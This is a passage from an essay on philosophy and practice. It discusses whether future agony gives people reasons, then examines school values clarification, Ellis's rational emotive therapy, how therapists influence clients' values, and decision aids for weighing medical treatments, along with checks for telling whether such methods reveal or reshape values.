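Dougherty acknowledges that defenders of the bias will reject his first premise, and that someone may reasonably trust her judgement about the hospital case more than his argument. He claims only that the argument should make her less confident. He also reports David Brink's objection that people are biased towards the future about their own pains but not about the pains of people elsewhere. This looks arbitrary, but a person could correct it either by dropping the bias or by extending it to everyone. Caspar Hare, whom Dougherty also cites, prefers to extend it.

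### Whether agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it

Even if no aim is irrational in itself, agony might give everyone a reason to avoid it. Shemmer (2020) writes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that philosophers mostly agree that a person in agony has a reason to try to stop it. They disagree about whether someone who doesn't yet care about future agony already has a reason to prevent it. Shemmer gives the example of a young mountaineer who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope. He knows he could end up in a wheelchair, and he doesn't care.

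Parfit thought that future agony gives this man a reason to be careful whatever he wants now. Street thinks that only a person's present desires give her reasons, so on her view he has none unless a fall would prevent something he wants now. Sobel agrees with Parfit that the man has this reason but derives it from desires. He argues that being in agony includes disliking it, which is a kind of desire, so everyone in agony has a reason to make it stop. He adds the principle that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. This gives the Tuesday man a reason on Monday to choose the mild operation, even if his indifference is not a mistake, but gives Indy no such reason if his detachment means that he won't dislike the pain.

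Shemmer objects that Sobel has not justified this principle. Sobel says that following it serves a person's concerns, but the dispute is over whether her later concerns should count now. It isn't enough that those concerns will be hers, just as she needn't celebrate today because she will have a birthday in ten years. The principle also seems to demand too much, since it would give a man who expects to lose his intellectual interests and care only about making money a reason to start helping his future self get rich. Shemmer thinks that future reasons only sometimes count in the present, depending on how far a person is justified in keeping her attitudes towards the future stable.

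Sobel could limit his principle to agony. That would deal with the man who will care only about money, but Sobel would then have to say why agony deserves special treatment. A philosopher who thinks reasons come only from desires can't simply answer that agony is worth avoiding. Even with the principle, Caligula would have a reason to prevent only his own future agony. To give him a reason to spare other people, Sobel would need something like the step from one person to everyone else that Korsgaard and Smith had trouble defending.

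Suppose Ana tells her friend that she doesn't care if a better-paid job leaves her with constant back pain at sixty. The friend should first check whether this is true because, as Shemmer emphasises, people often don't recognise what they care about. If she has spent years doing tedious exercises to protect her back, she probably cares more about her later self than she says. If he finds no such evidence, he can describe the pain to her and argue that she has a reason to avoid it. But he would then be telling her what he thinks she should care about, without having found a contradiction in her preferences.

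## Practices that promise to clarify values without imposing any

When Ana's friend argues that she has a reason to avoid back pain at sixty, they both know he is giving his own opinion. An opinion is harder to notice when it is part of a method. Teachers, therapists and doctors have used methods they hoped would help people work out what they value without pushing them towards any particular values.

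### Values clarification in schools

In 1966, Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon published *Values and Teaching*, which helped to start a movement in American schools called *values clarification*. They thought that conflicting messages about what matters had left many young people apathetic or inconsistent. Teachers were to help by asking questions, without hinting that any answer was good or right. Kazepides (1977), in *The Logic of Values Clarification*, lists the seven conditions that something had to meet before Raths and his colleagues would count it as a value. The person must:

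1. choose it freely
2. choose it from alternatives
3. choose it after considering the alternatives
4. prize and cherish it
5. affirm it publicly
6. act on it
7. act on it repeatedly, in some pattern of life

They used the term "value indicator" for anything that met only some of these conditions, such as a goal, a feeling or a worry. The teacher's job was to help students turn their indicators into values.

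The conditions exclude many of the things people care about most. Ana's love for her daughter fails them because she never considered alternatives to it. A man who gives to charity in secret, because he thinks it vulgar to advertise generosity, fails the fifth condition. A woman who follows her religion's rules because she thinks obeying God is not a matter of personal choice fails the first three, and might be proud of it. If a teacher helped her meet them, she would have to start seeing her faith as an option she had picked from several. She might still follow every rule but lose the value she began with, which was obedience.

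Raths and his colleagues had a view about how to live, which favoured choosing for oneself and being open about it. Kazepides quotes them as writing that, from their own set of values, it is "bad" not to use their process, and that people who don't use it are likely to live less rich lives. These statements undercut any reply that they were only defining a word.

Kazepides's main objection is that the method treats every value as a matter of preference, whether the subject is capital punishment or toothpaste. He reproduces a classroom conversation from the book in which students list alternatives to being honest in tests. The teacher tells them that each must decide for himself. A student called Ginger asks if this means they can decide whether to be honest in tests in this class. The teacher answers that they can decide on the value, but that he will insist on honesty in his tests and cheating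 will have consequences. Ginger and another student object that he is telling them what to value. Kazepides thinks the teacher should have taught them why honesty is not just a preference, and that without such a reason he can only threaten them.

The teacher's position is at least consistent, because he can forbid cheating without claiming to know what a student cares about. But he can no longer trust what students tell him about their values. A student who knows the teacher will punish her for cheating has a good reason to say she values honesty, and having to affirm her answer in front of the class gives her another.

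*The Values Clarification Movement* rejects the defence that the movement's founders never meant to replace moral education, because the founders refused to distinguish moral values from other values and offered their method as a substitute for teaching moral and religious values directly.

The founders did try to keep teachers' opinions out of the classroom. To that end, Harmin (1967) recommended the "value continuum", in which the class considers a full range of positions on a controversial issue. This is better than presenting one position, but someone still has to choose the ends of the range. A fifty-hour work week for parents may look moderate if the range runs from never working to never seeing one's children, but it will look less moderate if the range runs from twenty hours to fifty. According to Brandt (1988), an education writer and not the philosopher Richard Brandt, Harmin later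 conceded that people had sometimes misunderstood and misused values clarification, but insisted it was still valid.

When Alan Lockwood reviewed the research in 1978, he found little sound evidence that the programme had changed students' values or self-esteem. This does not show that the method helped students discover their values without changing them, because a method that did nothing would also have left those values unchanged.

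### Ellis's irrational beliefs

Kazepides traces values clarification to Carl Rogers's client-centred therapy, in which the therapist accepts the client's experiences unconditionally. Albert Ellis, who developed *rational emotive therapy* in the 1950s, worked very differently. *The Difference is Personal* (Nordlund, 2013) describes a film in which Ellis seems to argue forcefully with a client about her illogical thoughts. Ellis was treating people who had come to him in distress, whereas Richard Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" was a philosophical test of desires.

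Ellis thought that events upset people largely because of what they believe about them. Suppose Ana's firm passes her over for promotion and she feels worthless. Ellis would look for a belief that connects the event to the feeling, such as that she must succeed at everything important to be worth anything, and then dispute it. He published a list of beliefs he considered common and irrational. Many of them combine a claim that evidence could refute with a view about what matters. The table paraphrases four beliefs from his list and separates the claim from the view in each.

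| Belief | Possible factual mistake | Question about how to live |
|---|---|---|
| I need the approval of nearly everyone important to me | That I could not cope without it | How much is their approval worth? |
| I must be thoroughly competent to be worthwhile | That one failure will ruin everything else I do | What makes a person worthwhile? |
| Wicked people deserve severe blame and punishment | That blaming them will make them behave better | Do they deserve it anyway? |
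| It is easier to avoid difficulties than to face them | That avoiding them will save effort in the long run | How much is an easier future worth? |

Ellis had a general argument against the word "must". Nothing guarantees that Ana will succeed or that people will treat her fairly, so he thought it irrational to demand these things and sensible only to prefer them. This works well against someone who believes that she literally could not survive a rejection, but not against someone who says that she must keep a promise to her mother. She already knows that she could break the promise, and means that breaking it would be wrong.

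Ellis could reply that he leaves people's goals alone and only helps people hold them less rigidly. Often this is true. A student who would still love to pass her exam, but no longer thinks failing would be a catastrophe, wants the same thing as before. But suppose Ana's determination never to give up her Saturdays for money is an ideal in Gibbard's sense, one she wants to keep even if her feelings change. If Ellis persuades her that she merely prefers to keep her Saturdays, the ideal becomes something closer to a taste. He has then changed one of her values, even if she still spends every Saturday with her daughter.

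Ellis also argued that these beliefs make people miserable and get in the way of what they want. A Humean can accept this criticism if the client does want to be less miserable. But a sculptor may know that her perfectionism makes her unhappy and think the sculptures are worth it. To call her irrational, Ellis would need to assume that her happiness matters more than the sculptures. He openly recommended what he called long-range hedonism, the pursuit of enjoyment over a whole life. That philosophy is reasonable, but the sculptor can reject it without overlooking any fact.

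Aaron Beck, whose cognitive therapy is the other main therapy of this kind, preferred to call such beliefs maladaptive or dysfunctional. These words seem more neutral, because a therapist can ask what the client is trying to do and whether the belief helps. But the answer still depends on which of the client's aims the therapist has in mind, since the sculptor's perfectionism helps her work and damages her sleep.

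Gipps argues in *CBT: A Philosophical Critique* that many of the thoughts clients report in therapy are really attitudes. This is a difficulty for therapists who treat thoughts as events that pass through a client's mind and that she can learn to notice and question. Someone who thinks that life is not worth living is judging life, whether or not any words go through her head, so a therapist who questions that thought is questioning her. Gipps considers this a proper aim of therapy, though one that requires a strong relationship with the client. He adds that people with depression often have habitual gloomy thoughts that do not reflect the attitudes of their "better self". That is surely right about many patients, but a therapist who decides which self is the better one faces the same problem as Hausman did with Joe's regrets about cake.

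### Whether clients come to share their therapists' values

If therapists influence their patients' values, those values should become more like the therapists' own. David Rosenthal tested this in 1955 by measuring the moral values of 12 patients before and after therapy. Patients who improved tended to move towards their therapists' values on matters such as sex, aggression and authority, while those who did not improve tended to move away.

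Twelve patients is a very small sample, and the pattern has several possible explanations other than therapists passing on their values. If the person judging improvement shares the therapist's outlook, he may count agreement with it as a sign of health. Recovery can also make people's values more alike. A depressed man who has lost interest in his friends will probably value friendship more once he is well, which brings him closer to his therapist and to almost everyone else. He may also be regaining a value he had before he became ill.

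Researchers can look for a therapist's influence by comparing a client's values with those of therapists she never met. Suppose a client rates the importance of independence at 4 out of 10 before therapy and 6 afterwards, and her therapist rates it at 8. If the clinic's other therapists also average 8, she has moved equally towards all of them, and nothing suggests that her own therapist was responsible. If they average 3, his influence is more plausible. Researchers would need to see this pattern across many clients, randomly assigned to therapists, because people may choose a therapist whose values already attract them. Even then, they would know only that the therapists had made a difference. The therapists might have helped some clients form a value they had left open and talked others out of one they already had.

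### Weighing medical treatments

Patients often have to choose between treatments when no option is best for everyone. A *decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps patients consider which matter most to them. Some aids include a *values clarification exercise*, a more active task such as rating, ranking or choosing. Despite the shared name, these exercises have no particular connection with the values clarification movement in schools.

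*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested two such practices with 282 people who had had a cancer other than lung cancer. Participants imagined that they had early-stage lung cancer and could choose between surgery and a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy, with about equal chances of survival. Everyone read the same information. One group then ranked six features of treatments, such as side effects and short-term effects on daily life, from most to least important.

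Another group saw 12 pairs of unnamed treatments. In one pair, the first treatment had several, possibly severe, side effects and was very likely to remove the cancer, while the second had almost no side effects but was less certain to work. Participants marked on a nine-point scale how strongly they preferred one treatment. The program used each answer to choose the next pair, so that the participant would value the two treatments almost equally. At the end, it showed participants which features had mattered most in their answers, but did not recommend a treatment. *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* (Wickramasekera, Shackley and Rowen, 2025) describes choice exercises, a closely related method, as a way to "reveal" patients' preferences for features of a treatment.

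The paired exercise changed which treatment people favoured. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores meant a preference for radiotherapy, people who did no exercise averaged 6.28 and those who did the paired one averaged 5.00. The exercise apparently moved people towards surgery, though one sentence in the paper's results gives the opposite direction. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have made the main benefit of surgery, its greater certainty of success, more evident to some people. If so, participants may have discovered what they wanted. But repeatedly comparing very certain treatments with very uncertain ones may also have made certainty seem more important than before.

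Participants' own impressions don't show whether an exercise revealed a preference or formed it, because either could feel equally enlightening. Those who did no exercise rated their clarity about their values at 82 out of 100 on average, and those who did the paired exercise at 81. Some exercises do feel more helpful than others. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, people rated how far each of five methods had made them aware of their preferences, and the averages ranged from 2.8 to 3.8 out of 5.

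### Measuring whether a choice fits a patient's values

Researchers usually measure fit by asking the patient about her goals or preferences, recording what she chose, and calculating how well the two match (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013, *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*). Only 13 of the 86 trials that Sepucha and colleagues examined had measured fit, and those 13 defined a match in quite different ways.

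The broadest recent review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 trials up to March 2022. In the 21 trials that measured whether choices matched patients' informed values, patients who used decision aids were 1.75 times as likely to make a matching choice. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports only moderate confidence in this result because so few of the trials contributed to it.

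The figure also combines being informed with choosing in line with one's values. Most of these trials, the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) explains, used a measure that covers a patient's knowledge, her attitude to the option and whether she took it up. A choice that matches her attitude can therefore fail because she knew too little. Suppose that 80 of every 100 patients make a choice that matches their attitude, with or without the aid. If 30 per cent of those 80 know enough without the aid and 55 per cent know enough with it, the number of successes rises from 24 to 44. The aid has nearly doubled the success rate without helping anyone match a choice to a value. Decision aids do greatly improve people's knowledge, which is valuable in itself.

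*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed trials that compared people who did a values clarification exercise with people who did not. Across 11 trials, the exercises reduced choices that conflicted with people's stated values by about 4 in every 100. The best results came from methods in which patients score how much each feature matters and a program calculates which treatment fits their scores.

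Witteman and colleagues suggest that this apparent advantage may arise because the method and the measure are so alike. Suppose 100 patients enter their scores at random, and each of two treatments comes out ahead half the time. If the patients then choose at random, about 50 choices will match their scores. If the program instead displays the better-scoring treatment, 40 patients simply take it, and the other 60 choose at random, about 70 choices will match, even though no patient has learned anything about her values. Something similar may have happened in the lung-cancer study, where choices matched stated values more often after the paired exercise. The researchers added this measure after collecting the data. They also inferred the values of the people who did the exercise from their earlier choices between disguised versions of the two treatments, whereas people who did no exercise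 ranked the features only after stating which treatment they preferred.

There is also evidence that different exercises produce different values. In a 2013 trial that Witteman and colleagues include, men considered whether to be screened for prostate cancer. Rating and ranking the features made the risk of dying seem more important. Making a series of choices between options slightly reduced the number who named it as most important. Neither exercise affected whether they intended to be screened. Because the researchers assigned the men to the exercises at random, the two exercises cannot both have simply revealed what the men already considered most important.

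More recent reviews do not resolve this. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, searched for trials with cancer patients up to November 2025 to study how much patients knew, how conflicted they felt and how satisfied they were. A patient could do well on all three even if she had adopted her doctor's priorities. Measuring regret does not help much either. Stacey and colleagues found no difference in regret between people who used decision aids and those who did not, and someone who had taken on her doctor's values might have nothing to regret.

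### Checks on any such method

No single check can show that a method only reveals values, but several can expose particular ways it might be forming or changing them. A friend, therapist or doctor could use most of these checks without running an experiment.

One practice is to record what people say they value before the method begins. *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making*, a trial with patients considering an implanted heart pump, did something similar by surveying them before and after their formal education about the device. An early record makes a shift visible and prevents people from rewriting their earlier opinions to fit what they have just decided, but it does not show whether the method revealed, formed or changed a value. The first question can also influence people, who may make up an answer on the spot and then defend it to seem consistent.

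Changing the order of the questions can reveal the kind of influence Ana's friend had when he began with her rent. Suppose a counsellor randomly starts half his clients with questions about money and half with questions about free time, and 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second choose the better-paid job. Unless the difference is due to chance, at least 20 per cent of his clients would have chosen differently if he had begun with the other subject, though he cannot tell which ones. Even if the two groups chose alike, the order might have affected some clients, because opposite shifts can cancel out. Changing the order also cannot make up for questions he never asks. Witteman and colleagues warn that when designers choose the features in advance, patients may be unable to add others that matter to them. If every question is about money or free time, a client who cares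 most about working with her friends may never get to say so.

Someone who offers an argument for one choice should offer an equally good one for the other. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment with Allais's gambles, many people moved towards whichever argument they read. If Ana changes her mind after each argument, she probably has no settled view. If she keeps her view after hearing both, it at least doesn't come from hearing only one side. It is hard to tell, though, when two arguments are equally strong. A counsellor could test them on other people beforehand, but an argument that appeals to family duty will seem stronger to people who already value family duty, so the result depends on whom he asks. Balance is also a mistake when the question is purely factual, such as whether the liquid someone is about to drink is gin or petrol.

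People should also be free to reject the rule and keep the preference. If a program adds up a patient's scores and recommends surgery, but she still prefers radiotherapy, she should be able to change her scores, add a feature or say that the program is wrong to add them up. Adding up scores assumes that enough of one benefit can make up for the lack of another, but a patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions may think that no benefit could make up for receiving one. If she can only revise her scores, she has to correct a firm principle as if it were a careless answer. This check works less well with people who defer to programs or experts, because they may accept a rule they are free to reject, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did with the reversed rules. A counsellor could watch for this by including a bad rule in a practice exercise and explaining afterwards that it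 was bad, but shouldn't do this with a real medical decision.

The last check is to have somebody else ask the person again some weeks later, without the guide present. The setting should be neutral and the questions different, so that she is not just trying to please the guide or remembering what she told him. If her answer has returned to what it was before the conversation, the shift was probably temporary. A lasting shift may have been a discovery, but it may also be the result of successful indoctrination.

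The timing is difficult too. Sepucha and colleagues describe a dispute in which some researchers want to assess a decision early, before learning the outcome can colour people's memories, while others think people keep reinterpreting a decision after making it, so later measurements matter as well. The heart-pump trial surveyed patients again after one month and after six. For Ana, the best time is probably a few weeks after the conversation but before she accepts either job. Once she has started work, her answer may reflect what the job is like or a wish to feel that she chose well.
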